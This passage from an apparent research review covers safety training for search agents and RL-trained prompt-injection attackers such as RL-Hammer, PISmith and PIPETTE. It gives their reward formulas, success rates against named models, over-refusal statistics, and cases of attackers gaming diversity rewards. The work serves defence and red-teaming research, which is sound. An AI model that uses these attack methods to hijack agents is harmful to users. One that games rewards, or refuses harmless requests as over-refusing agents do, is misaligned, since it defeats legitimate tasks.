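The helpfulness score gives the agent a reason to answer rather than refuse. A flat refusal gets a final score of 1. An informative answer gets 3 if the judge considers it safe and −1.5 if not, so if it has probability p of being judged safe, its expected score is 4.5p − 1.5. Ignoring the small query term, this is higher than the score for a refusal when p is above about 56%. In a version without the helpfulness score, every safe answer scored 4, including a flat refusal, so a useful answer could never score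 higher than a refusal.

### Safer answers and more refusals

Compared with training the same agent only for accuracy, SafeSearch training reduced the average rate of harmful answers across the three test sets from 52.0% to 8.5% for the 7B agent and from 67.8% to 26.1% for a 3B agent. Accuracy on factual questions stayed about the same. Harmful answers also fell on RRB and StrongREJECT, which supplied no training data, but the 3B agent still gave harmful answers to 48.9% of the disguised WildTeaming requests.

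Zhan and colleagues then removed parts of the reward. The first three numeric columns below show the 7B agent's averages over the three harmful test sets. The last column gives refusals on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Reward | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers | Harmful requests that led to a search (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
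|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 52.0 | 2.56 | 68.0 | 1.0 |
| Full SafeSearch reward | 8.5 | 2.66 | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| Without query scores | 14.5 | 2.48 | 33.8 | Not reported |
| Without helpfulness score | 7.4 | 1.99 | 21.4 | 27.3 |
| Without either | 4.5 | 1.89 | 6.2 | Not reported |

The simplest safety reward produced the lowest rate of harmful answers, but its safe answers were also the least helpful. Adding the helpfulness score made answers more useful but somewhat less safe, and adding the query scores then restored part of the lost safety. The size of this last effect is surprising, because a single unsafe query lowers the reward by less than 0.02, while the rewards for an unsafe answer and a flat refusal differ by 1.25. The query scores may matter mainly when several attempts earn the same final score and differ only in how the agent searched.

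The gain in helpfulness depends on the judge. GPT-OSS-20B scored answers for both the training rewards and the main tests, and it agreed with human safety labels on 89.1% of 192 answers. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged the agents instead, SafeSearch training still greatly reduced harmful answers, for example from 91.5% to 15.7% on WildTeaming. But the SafeSearch agent's safe answers were no more helpful than those of the agent trained for accuracy, and were less helpful on two of the three sets.

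The clearest drawback is the increase in over-refusal, from 1.0% to 12.1%. Zhan and colleagues point out that some of these refusals included useful alternatives. Still, the agent's harmless training questions were ordinary trivia, which gave it little practice with harmless requests that look dangerous.

### COMPASS and the steps between search and answer

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, object that SafeSearch training scores only the queries and the final answer. An agent can also go wrong while reasoning or while picking evidence from documents. It can even divide a harmful request into several innocent-looking queries, each of which would earn the bonus for a safe search. COMPASS instead looks for the step where an attempt starts to go wrong and trains the agent to take a safer one:

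1. Qwen2.5-7B works on a harmful request as a search agent. A tree search explores different ways to continue, with up to six steps on each path.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores each intermediate step for how well it advances the harmful goal while looking innocent. These scores direct the search towards risky paths without running each one to the end.
3. From a path that ends in a harmful answer, the program selects the first risky step, the step after it and the final answer. It also takes some risky steps from paths that ended safely.
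4. Qwen2.5-7B reviews each selected step, identifies the danger and writes a safer replacement.

In one example, the user asks for a statement implying that homeless people are lazy. The agent's next query asks about common stereotypes of homelessness, and the replacement asks about the main causes of homelessness. Each pair contains the history so far, the safe step and the unsafe step. Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from such pairs without a separate reward. It increases

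m = ln[π(safe) / π₀(safe)] − ln[π(unsafe) / π₀(unsafe)],

where π is the probability that the agent assigns to a step and π₀ is the probability before this training. The value of m starts at zero. If training doubles the probability of the safe step and halves that of the unsafe one, m rises to ln 4, or about 1.39.

The next table gives average percentages over the same three harmful test sets and three sets of factual questions. GPT-4o-mini was the safety judge.

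| Agent | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful | Correct | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.1 | 28.4 | 27.3 | 30.1 |
| Trained for accuracy | 57.8 | 34.1 | 43.9 | 31.1 |
| SafeSearch training | 20.0 | 33.1 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| COMPASS | 18.0 | 35.3 | 14.6 | 34.1 |

COMPASS used 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 factual questions, far fewer than SafeSearch training. It also took about 22 GPU hours instead of 175, although the 22-hour figure appears to exclude DeepSeek-V3.2's computation. Correcting unsafe steps provided much of the benefit even without the tree search. When Shen and colleagues replaced the search with unguided attempts, the average rate of harmful answers was 28.1%, still far below the untrained agent's 52.1%.

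COMPASS's lead over SafeSearch training is less certain, because Shen and colleagues trained their own copy of the SafeSearch agent, which may have been weaker than the original. On WildTeaming, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 15.7% of the original's answers harmful, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 46.4% of the copy's answers harmful. The two judges had different instructions, but their rates for the untrained agents were fairly similar, at 91.2% and 86.2%. The evaluation of COMPASS also does not test for over-refusal. This is a serious gap, because the method can teach an agent to avoid a query about stereotypes that a teacher or journalist might reasonably send.

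### Harmless examples that resemble the attacks

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful training examples. For instance, a request for help creating a fake testimonial video has a harmful aim, but it also contains ordinary phrases such as "create a video" and "can you help me". A model trained to refuse this request can learn to associate all of it with refusing, including the ordinary phrases. The paper calls these harmless parts refusal triggers.

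To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful aim from each training request and keep everything else. A Llama-3 model without safeguards refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests before safety training and 100% after training only on refusals. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight in training, the model still refused 71.4%. When GPT-4o rewrote the requests to be much less like the originals, refusals fell to 45.4%. The model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that were closer to the harmful training data.

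The same rewritten requests, paired with helpful answers, can therefore serve as the harmless half of the training data. In tests without retrieval, Xue and colleagues compared 248 of them with about 22,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives percentages for the same Llama-3 model. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and the JailbreakBench column covers that benchmark's harmless requests.

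| Training | Harmless data | GSM8K refused | JailbreakBench refused | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Harmful SorryBench prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.0 | 10.0 | 16.8 | 85.7 |
| Supervised | General | 95.8 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 1.4 |
| Supervised | Matched | 1.0 | 56.0 | 59.2 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | General | 0.0 | 67.0 | 98.5 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | Matched | 0.0 | 18.0 | 57.1 | 25.3 |

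In supervised training, using about ninety times as many general examples as matched ones left the model refusing almost everything, even arithmetic. The matched examples removed nearly all the refusals on maths and many of the others, but the model still refused more than half of the hard OR-Bench prompts and answered more harmful ones than before. Xue and colleagues write that matched data brought refusals below their starting level, but in their figures for supervised training, refusals mostly remained above it.

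The exact percentages may not carry over to other models. A model that refuses 96% of maths problems has evidently been pushed unusually hard towards refusal, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. But matched data also had an advantage in a Qwen model and with reinforcement learning. That advantage fits the results for SafeSearch training, where trivia questions preserved accuracy but did not prevent over-refusal.

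### Harmless questions with harmful passages

In RAG, the harmless training examples need to resemble the attacks in both their wording and their documents, as RAGRefuse, a test set by Maskey and colleagues, illustrates. It covers medicine, chemistry, cybersecurity, finance, law and a general category, with three, five or seven passages for each question. The passages follow fifteen arrangements of harmless and harmful text, some all of one kind and others mixed.

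Llama rarely refused a harmless question when all the passages were harmless. Placing one harmful passage between two harmless ones roughly doubled its refusals. It refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law. Professionals in all three fields might have good reason to ask about dangerous things.

Some of these refusals may have been unrelated to safety. The prompt tells the model to use only the passages, and in three of the fifteen arrangements every passage is harmful, so they may not contain the answer to a harmless question. Unlike Indira Saravanan and Fraser, Maskey and colleagues did not count replies about missing information separately.

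Maskey and colleagues reduced the refusals without further training. They averaged the model's internal activations over harmless questions that it answered with clean passages, and again over harmless questions that it refused with contaminated ones. The difference between the averages is a steering vector v. While the model writes, the program changes the activation h for each token to

h′ = h + αv,

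where α sets the strength of the change. Over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen1.5-7B.

These results probably overstate the benefit. Maskey and colleagues chose the steering strength and layer using part of the test set, and picked the setting that produced the most direct answers. They give no figure for how often the steered models refused harmful questions, so a vector that suppressed all refusals would have produced the same numbers. The judge also did not check whether the new answers were correct or free of material from the harmful passages.

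### From an attack log to a training set

Each of these studies covers only part of the process of turning a log of attacks into a training set. The following steps combine those parts. All the numbers in the steps are invented.

1. **Confirm the failures.** An attacker makes 10,000 attempts, and 1,000 really succeed. A judge that is right 90% of the time flags 900 of these, but also 900 of the 9,000 failed attempts. Half of the 1,800 flagged attempts are therefore false alarms. A second judge, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, keeps 810 real successes and 90 false ones. Human reviewers then remove the 90.
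2. **Remove near-duplicates.** The 810 attacks fall into 90 groups, each with its own goal and disguise. Keeping at most three from each group leaves 240 attacks.
3. **Store the documents.** The program saves each query with every search the agent made and every passage it read.
4. **Write the desired answers.** Each of the 240 attacks gets an answer that withholds the harmful part and helps with whatever is legitimate.
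5. **Add matched benign queries.** A writer removes the harmful aim from each attack and keeps the rest. Each of the 240 benign queries appears twice, once with clean passages and once with a harmful passage among them. The set now has 720 examples.
6. **Hold out attacks for testing.** The program sets aside 18 of the 90 groups, with their benign partners. That is 48 attacks and 96 benign examples, which leaves 576 examples for training.

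The assumed judge is about as accurate as GPT-OSS-20B. In practice, a second judge would help less than in this example because judges tend to make some of the same mistakes. Any remaining false alarms would train the agent to avoid answers that were fine. Removing near-duplicates keeps one successful trick from dominating the training, since the set's coverage depends more on its 90 groups than on its 810 attacks.

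Researchers need the stored documents to reliably reproduce a failure after the search index changes. They can also look for the cause by rerunning the query without the documents. If the agent still gives the harmful answer, the problem lies in the model's response to the request. If it refuses, the retrieved text contributed to the failure, and the training example should include that text.

If the desired answer to an attack withholds anything, it should give safety as the reason, even when the documents also lack the information. For a benign query, the right answer may simply be that the information is missing.

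For benign queries, the model can often write its own training answers. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, an eight-billion-parameter model answered each attack-style benign prompt four times, and one of the non-refusals became the training example. This kept 91% of the prompts and dropped those the model refused all four times. If the model's 17.5% refusal rate had applied equally to every prompt, only about one in a thousand would have been dropped, so the model must have refused some prompts almost every time. These are the clearest cases of over-refusal, so a person or another model should write answers for them.

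A random split in the last step would put attacks very similar to the training attacks into the test set and make the defence look better than it is. Tests should also include attacks from a different source than the training data, as when SafeSearch was tested on RRB and StrongREJECT.

The agent also needs to train on ordinary questions so that it does not lose its ability to search. Shen and colleagues used four for every safety example, a ratio that would add 2,304 here. Refusals can be a small part of the training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites earlier work on chat models in which refusals made up about 5% of the training examples, yet the trained models answered about 95% of toxic prompts safely.

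### Supervised examples and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning needs a desired answer for every query, while reinforcement learning needs only the queries and a judge. DPO lies between them, since it uses a fixed set of examples but also includes answers the agent should avoid. Shen and colleagues compared supervised training with two forms of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, using training sets of similar size. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on three test sets and of correct answers on TriviaQA.

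| Training | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming | TriviaQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 32.3 | 86.8 | 38.2 |
| Supervised | 6.9 | 3.5 | 27.6 | 32.6 |
| DPO on final answers | 20.6 | 22.0 | 36.2 | 40.6 |
| DPO on individual steps (COMPASS) | 14.1 | 16.6 | 23.2 | 45.4 |

Shen and colleagues describe COMPASS as consistently better than both alternatives, but supervised training was much safer on plain harmful requests. However, supervised training made the agent worse at ordinary questions than it had been without training. Training on individual steps was better than training on final answers in every column.

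Xue and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off between supervised training and reinforcement learning. With matched harmless data, their Llama model refused 18% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests after reinforcement learning and 56% after supervised training. But it answered 25.3% of harmful SorryBench prompts after reinforcement learning and 8.0% after supervised training. These differences partly reflect how strongly each method pushed towards refusal, so they do not show that either is better in general.

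The results of supervised training also depend heavily on the examples. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that one safety dataset made reasoning models safer, while two others had little effect or did harm, and that gains in safety often came with weaker reasoning. Better example answers may avoid some of these problems. In *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) replaced standard refusals with varied answers that a consistently safe character would give. Their models resisted unfamiliar kinds of attack better than models with standard supervised training, and refused fewer harmless queries.

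Training a search agent with reinforcement learning takes more resources, because each attempt involves real searches and a judge. But the agent can learn from its own current mistakes, and from new attacks if the attacker keeps learning too, as with the co-trained defenders described earlier. The agent also needs a reward for doing the task. Yang, Padarha and colleagues trained one agent on 32,000 harmful requests with only a penalty for internal activations associated with harmful searches. The agent either stopped searching or sent a meaningless placeholder as its query. When they combined the penalty with a reward for answering ordinary questions, the agent became as safe as the original model and kept nearly all its accuracy. Adding 8,000 harmful requests to that training brought no further improvement.

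## When more attacks gave a weaker defence

A defender can learn very little from thousands of successful attacks if most of them repeat the same few tricks. In November 2026, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology reported an apparent case of this. They collected training data with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer. PISmith produced two-thirds more successful attacks, but the model retrained on them was easier to hijack than the one retrained on RL-Hammer's.

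Both attackers write indirect prompt injections. A program places each injection directly into the tool output or document that the target reads, so these attacks never pass through a retriever.

### RL-Hammer and the easier second target

In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite harmful instructions, such as one to unlock the user's front door, so that an agent would obey them. The attacker writes eight versions of each instruction. A program inserts each version into a tool's output, and a fixed rule checks whether the agent took the harmful action with the right details.

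Ordinary GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% against an undefended Llama-3.1-8B. Against commercial models and models trained to resist injections, it stayed near zero because successes were too rare to learn from. RL-Hammer therefore trains against an easy target and a hard one at the same time. An attack earns

- 1 if it works on both targets,
- α if it works only on the hard one,
- 1 − α if it works only on the easy one,
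- 0 if it works on neither,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, and one attack in a group of four works on the easy target while all four fail on the hard one. The rewards are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the first attack an advantage of 1.73, the same as for a full success, because normalisation removes the scale. Later, all four attacks may work on the easy target and one of them on the hard target too. The rewards are then 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the attack that works on both gets the 1.73. The easy target provides the training signal until the hard one can.

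Training the attacker on the easy target and then switching to the hard one failed because the attacker had become too specialised. Yin and colleagues' curriculum also switches targets, but it depends on the attacker already having some success against the next target.

The penalty for straying from the original model had held the attacker back, so Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues also removed it. They rewarded only successful attacks in a required format, because the attacker otherwise drifted into very long, repetitive text. When they rewarded the format separately, the attacker learned the format instead of learning to attack.

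The table gives success rates (%) on 100 held-out cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent only two tools. Each trained attacker had trained against the target in its row and at least one easier model.

| Target | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 92 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 92 |
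| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 83 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 77 |

Attacks transferred unevenly between targets. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 56% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1% against GPT-5 and never against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On AgentDojo, where agents have many more tools, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even when the researchers gave the models the harmful task openly, as the user's own request, GPT-4o completed it only 63% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, so RL-Hammer's rates were closer to the practical maximum than they look.

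### PISmith and rare successes

PISmith has no easy target to train against and tries to learn more from the few successes it finds. According to *PISmith*, ordinary GRPO fails against a strong defence in two ways. Either the attacker copies its first successes so closely that it stops exploring, or it keeps exploring and the many failures outweigh the rare successes in each update.

The remedy for the first problem is the entropy bonus that AdvGRPO later adapted. For the second problem, PISmith multiplies the advantage of each successful attack by

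γ = 1 + (γₘₐₓ − 1)(τ − r̄) / τ

whenever the average reward r̄ is below a threshold τ. Take a group of eight attacks with one success. GRPO gives the success an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the seven failures together exactly balance the success. If γₘₐₓ is 5 and τ is 0.5 (a value assumed here), γ is 4. The success then has an advantage of about 10.6, while the failures keep theirs.

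Multiplying does nothing when every attack fails, which fits PISmith's failure against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

Against a weaker target, GPT-5-nano, PISmith's single attacks succeeded 95% of the time on InjecAgent, compared with 86% for RL-Hammer and 11% for plain GRPO. Yin and colleagues cite these figures from PISmith's own evaluation, and Yin was the lead author of both papers. *AutoDojo* (2026), an outside comparison, trained PISmith and RL-Hammer first on the same budget and then on their published schedules, which were longer. The longer training improved both against nearly every defence, and PISmith improved substantially, so the gap between them depends partly on how long each one trains.

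### Rewards that measured the wording

Rewarding variety predates both systems. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained an attacker by rewarding attacks that were both effective and diverse, and their method also covered indirect injections. According to *AutoPI*, they measured an attack's style with embeddings. They also generated the scoring rules automatically, because an injection's goal can be anything the user doesn't want, even a reply in the wrong language, and no single judge covers every such goal.

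Without a reward for variety, RL-Hammer tends to end up using one pattern for every goal. In one training run, it put the same polite sentences before and after each harmful instruction. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues point out that an attacker could then discard the trained model and reuse the template. They tried four rewards for variety, three of which appear in the table. The middle columns show how similar the attacks are, so lower numbers mean more variety.

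| Reward for variety | BLEU (shared wording) | Embedding similarity | Similarity by GPT-4o-mini | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100 |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100 |
| Embedding | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98 |

Each reward largely or almost completely fixed the metric it was based on, and the attacks succeeded almost as often. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same strategy throughout. The attacker rewarded for low BLEU scores changed capitalization and swapped words. The one rewarded for distance between embeddings put an irrelevant trivia question before the same core command.

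A language model's judgment was no safer as a reward. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, its similarity score fell from 0.96 to zero, but embedding similarity did not change.

Separate training runs produced different strategies, one deferential and another commanding. Pooling attacks from several runs might therefore give more real variety than rewarding one attacker for variety, though each extra run requires as much training as the first.

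### What happened when a model trained on the attacks

In the November 2026 experiment, researchers tested how useful such collections are as training data. They ran both attackers against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks and kept every attack that worked. They then used reinforcement learning to retrain Qwen3-4B separately on each collection, and tested the two retrained models with three attacks that neither had seen. Zorz (2026) reports the results in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, published on the news site Help Net Security. The number of attacks per broken task in the table is calculated from the other figures.

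| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 385 of 560 (68.75%) | 187 of 560 (33.39%) |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Working attacks per broken task | 18.5 | 22.9 |
| Test tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three attacks | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore reflect known weak spots and are a poor guide to how often either model would fail in ordinary use.

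The test is also small. If the two results came from separate samples, a gap of eight tasks or more would arise by chance about one time in ten. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four setups, which is some support, but if each setup had a 50% chance of going that way, at least three would do so 31% of the time. The experiment also compares two different attackers, so the collections differ in more than size.

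This is modest evidence that extra attacks can do harm, and stronger evidence that the number of attacks poorly predicts their training value. PISmith's collection was larger and came from about twice as many tasks, but the model trained on it gained no visible benefit from either.

### Many wordings of one technique

The team attributes the gap at least partly to attackers repeating themselves. Once an attacker finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it reuses that technique on other tasks. PISmith and RL-Hammer both have checks meant to force variety, but Zorz explains that these measure differences in wording. By the researchers' own measure, both collections of attacks gained little variety after the early part of training, which suggests that most of the later attacks were rewordings.

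RL-Hammer's collection had more attacks per broken task than PISmith's, so repetition alone doesn't explain why PISmith's did worse. PISmith's attacks would also have to use fewer techniques, or techniques less like the three in the test.

Repetition also does not explain why extra copies would do harm instead of having no effect. The defender may learn to treat the repeated pattern as the sign of an injection and become more likely to follow instructions in text that lacks it. *AutoPI* reports a similar effect in Anthropic's training of Claude Opus 5.5, where training to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted in.

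*AutoPI* also describes two studies that bear more directly on the cause. In the first, on a defence called ReTA, researchers added attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker to a model's training. The attacks clustered on two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The increase is small, but the study tests the effect of adding more attacks more directly than the comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer does. The second study, on jailbreaks, kept the size of the training set fixed and varied the range of attack skills in it. Models trained on a wider range resisted unseen attacks better. This design separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the comparison of PISmith and RL-Hammer could not do.

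A defence trained on a narrow range of attacks can also look strong at first. SecAlign trains models to resist injections using two simple types of attack, and its developers reported that the models withstood stronger, unfamiliar ones. RL-Hammer later succeeded 98% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model built with SecAlign's successor.

### Counting techniques

*AutoPI* counts techniques using PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts injections by how the text is constructed to mislead the model. The taxonomy has six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Faking the structure of a conversation and hiding the instruction in another language are different techniques, whatever the wording. Changing capital letters or adding trivia does not change the technique, so it does not count towards coverage.

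In *AutoPI*'s tests on AgentDojo, one version of its prompted attacker kept revising an injection known to work, while another worked through the whole taxonomy. With 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, the first broke 67.0% of the scenarios using 20 techniques, and the second broke 42.9% using 31. None of the three rival attackers used more than 22 techniques, including the one trained by Yin and colleagues, which had the highest success rate.

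ASPIRE, another system for attacking agents, shows the same split more sharply. *AutoPI* reports that a search that kept exploiting what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. The exploring search is probably the better source of training data, despite its lower success rate.

An attacker that tries many techniques can leave some of them only partly explored. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with an adaptive attacker that had 150 attempts per scenario, and the model resisted the attacks in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could only use injections that imitate a new turn in the conversation, the model resisted in 36%. The restricted attacker did better because it used all its attempts on one technique, which the general attacker had not fully explored.

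*AutoPI* counts a technique as covered after a single success. That suits a test of a model, where one working technique is enough to break it, but it is a weak measure of a training set. Suppose two techniques make up 45% of a collection's attacks each, and ten others 1% each. The collection covers twelve techniques, but its effective number of techniques is only about 3.3 by the formula that Liu, Jiang and colleagues used for Self-RedTeam's tactics. A much smaller collection spread evenly over the same twelve would score 12 and give the defender far more balanced practice.

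The labels also have limits, because a language model assigns them and an injection that combines several techniques gets several labels, even if only one technique made it succeed. *AutoPI* also did not train a defender on its attacks, so it did not test whether their wider coverage leads to a stronger defence.

### PIPETTE's reward for new techniques

The researchers who compared PISmith and RL-Hammer also built their own system, PIPETTE. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward the first time a technique works. Later attacks that use the same technique earn only the ordinary reward for success. Google DeepMind follows the same principle with Gemini 4, whose automated attacker earns reward for new manipulation techniques but not for new wordings.

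PIPETTE also teaches the defending agent to check every step it plans against the user's request before taking it. Agents hardened by standard methods can learn to stop whenever the data looks suspicious, which defeats the attack but also abandons the user's task.

On AgentDojo, standard injection attacks succeeded in fewer than 0.5% of attempts on average against each of two small models trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries did better. On the three models tested this way, they broke up to four of the 40 weak spots (10%) used in the earlier comparison.

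The training did not seem to reduce the agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. Without any attack, the hardened Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of its tasks, compared with 61.86% for the original. Those percentages match 63 and 60 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, so the difference is probably only three tasks, which is too small to treat as a gain.

These hijacking rates are much lower than the 27.5% and 47.5% for the models trained on the older collections, even though the attackers had many tries. But PIPETTE changes both the attacks and how the defender learns to respond to them. An agent that checks every action against the user's request might resist most injections even after training on a narrow set of attacks. Training one defender on PISmith's collection with this check, and another on PIPETTE's attacks without it, would separate the two effects.

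An attacker could also game the reward for new techniques by adding the outward signs of a new technique to an attack that still relies on an old one. The attack would still work, and it would earn the extra reward if the classifier detected only the addition. RL-Hammer gamed GPT-4o-mini's similarity judgments in much the same way. A stricter program could remove the supposedly new part, rerun the attack, and give the extra reward only if the attack then failed.

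### Query attacks on RAG

The repetition behind these results also affects attackers that write queries. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on thriller plots, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the loss of variety in three new training runs. The runs trained a Qwen2.5-14B attacker and a Phi-4-mini defender together, without retrieval, and rewarded the attacker only for success. After 24 updates, the average distance in meaning between its attacks on the same goal had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level. Over the same period, its success rate on first attempts against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

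Tava measured variety with embeddings, a method that RL-Hammer's attacker learned to exploit. Tava's attacker was not rewarded for variety, so its training did not encourage this. The measure still can't show how many techniques disappeared.

In two of the three runs, the variety of attacks rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling. Each update used 1,536 attacks, and the typical success rate rose from 4.2% in the first three updates to 40.1% in the last three, or from roughly 65 successes per update to 616. Training data that includes every successful attack will therefore come mostly from the late, repetitive period. Sampling equally from each stage of training would be an easy way to correct this, even without a list of techniques.

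The defender's response carries over less well. PIPETTE's check compares each action with the user's request, which works because the injected command comes from somebody else. When the user is the attacker, the harmful action would match the request and pass. The check could help a RAG system ignore a retrieved page that contains commands, but it offers no obvious protection against pages that only contain false claims, as ReGENT's do, or that make a harmless question look dangerous, as TabooRAG's do.

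PISmith's own tests are closer to RAG than the November experiment was, but they still omit the retrieval step. The researchers trained the attacker on 100 question-answering examples and tested it on thirteen datasets, including Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which RIPRAG's tests also used. The program inserts the injection into the target's context, so the text does not have to rank above other documents to get there.

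A search step also makes it harder to separate wording from technique. Two phrasings of the same disguised request are near-copies for a chat model, but in RAG they may retrieve different passages, and one may fail while the other draws out a harmful answer. CREST-Search's keyword injection depends on this. Discarding every rewording would therefore lose some distinct failures, while keeping them all would mean counting copies again. A reasonable compromise is to treat two successful queries as different if they use different techniques or succeed because of different documents. Rerunning each query with the other's documents would help to tell these cases apart.

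A direct test for RAG would train copies of the same model on two equally large sets of successful attack queries, one built from a few techniques and the other from many. The retriever would run during both training and testing, and the test attacks would use techniques absent from both sets. The benign queries would need to cover the same range of techniques as the attacks, because otherwise training on more varied attacks could also increase over-refusal.

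## Human and automated attackers compared

A useful comparison of human and automated attackers measures coverage (how many distinct failures each finds), realism (how closely their attacks resemble what real people write), and cost per success or distinct failure. Most published comparisons measure only one or two of these, and few test both kinds of attacker under equal conditions.

### Coverage, realism and cost

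Coverage depends on what counts as a distinct failure. A researcher might count the scenarios an attacker breaks, the techniques that work (as PIPETTE does), or combinations of technique and harm type. Let H be the set of failures humans find and A the set an automated attacker finds. Each side's coverage is the size of its set, |H| or |A|. An operator who can afford both also needs to know how many distinct failures they find in total, |H ∪ A|, and how many of those only the automated attacker finds, |A \ H|.

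Realism can mean resemblance to ordinary users, who cause failures by accident, or to real attackers, who cause them on purpose. One way to measure it is to mix human and generated queries and ask people to sort them. If they are right only half the time, they can't tell the two apart. Another way is to compare the embeddings of the human and generated queries. An attack is also unrealistic if it needs more access than a real attacker would have, however natural its wording.

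Cost per success is the total cost divided by the number of successful attacks, and cost per distinct failure is the same total divided by the number of distinct failures. The total should include wages or prizes, computing, training the attacker and checking the results. In the following invented example, human testers and a trained attacker test the same RAG system.

| | Human testers | Trained attacker |
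|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $4,000 | $1,500 |
| Successful attacks | 200 | 3,000 |
| Cost per success | $20 | $0.50 |
| Distinct failures | 80 | 12 |
| Cost per distinct failure | $50 | $125 |

The trained attacker costs one-fortieth as much as the humans per success, but two and a half times as much per distinct failure. If the humans also found 8 of the 12 failures it found, an operator who had already paid them would get 4 new failures for $1,500, or $375 each.

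The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many failures neither side found. The humans found two-thirds of the failures that the trained attacker found, so they may have found about two-thirds of all failures, which would make the total about 120. The two sides together found 84, which would leave about 36 undiscovered. This estimate is probably too low, because some failures are easy for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap.

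Reusing the attacker can make it cheaper per failure than human testers. If $1,200 of the $1,500 went on training, a second test would cost $300. If the attacker again found 12 distinct failures, each would cost $25, half the cost per failure with human testers.

### A crowd against a search program

*The Attacker Moves Second* compares human attackers with an automated one on the same defences. The researchers ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each challenge, participants wrote an injection to be placed in a tool's output. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, then revise the injection and try again. The challenges came from AgentDojo, so the injections did not pass through a retriever.

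The automated attack was a search that prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to revise earlier attempts. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and a program chose which attempts to revise next. The search could query the target up to 800 times. The human and automated attacks had 29 scenarios in common, each a combination of a task, a model and a defence.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken (%) |
|---|---|
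| All participants together | 100 |
| Best participant who tried all 29 | 75 |
| Search attack | 69 |

The search attack beat two of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios and came within about two scenarios of the best. The crowd as a whole broke every scenario, so the search attack broke no new ones. It may still have found techniques that nobody in the crowd used, but a count of broken scenarios can't show this.

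The crowd's perfect score partly reflects its size, because many attempts can produce at least one success even if each is unlikely to work. The search attack ran only once per scenario, and the researchers expect that several independent runs would have improved its results considerably.

The crowd's size also affects the comparison of query efficiency. The researchers found the crowd more efficient, but they counted a query budget as sufficient if any one participant succeeded within it. With a budget of 50 queries each, 300 people could make up to 15,000 queries in total, compared with 800 for the search attack.

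*The Attacker Moves Second* gives two general reasons why human and automated attackers are hard to compare. First, human skill varies widely. Beginners, or people who repeatedly submit the same text, may account for most attempts in an open competition, so an average understates what a skilled attacker can do. Second, an attempt takes a person much longer than it takes a program, so a program that needs many more attempts may still be faster or find more failures overall. Participants also put more effort into some scenarios than others, while the search attack followed the same procedure each time.

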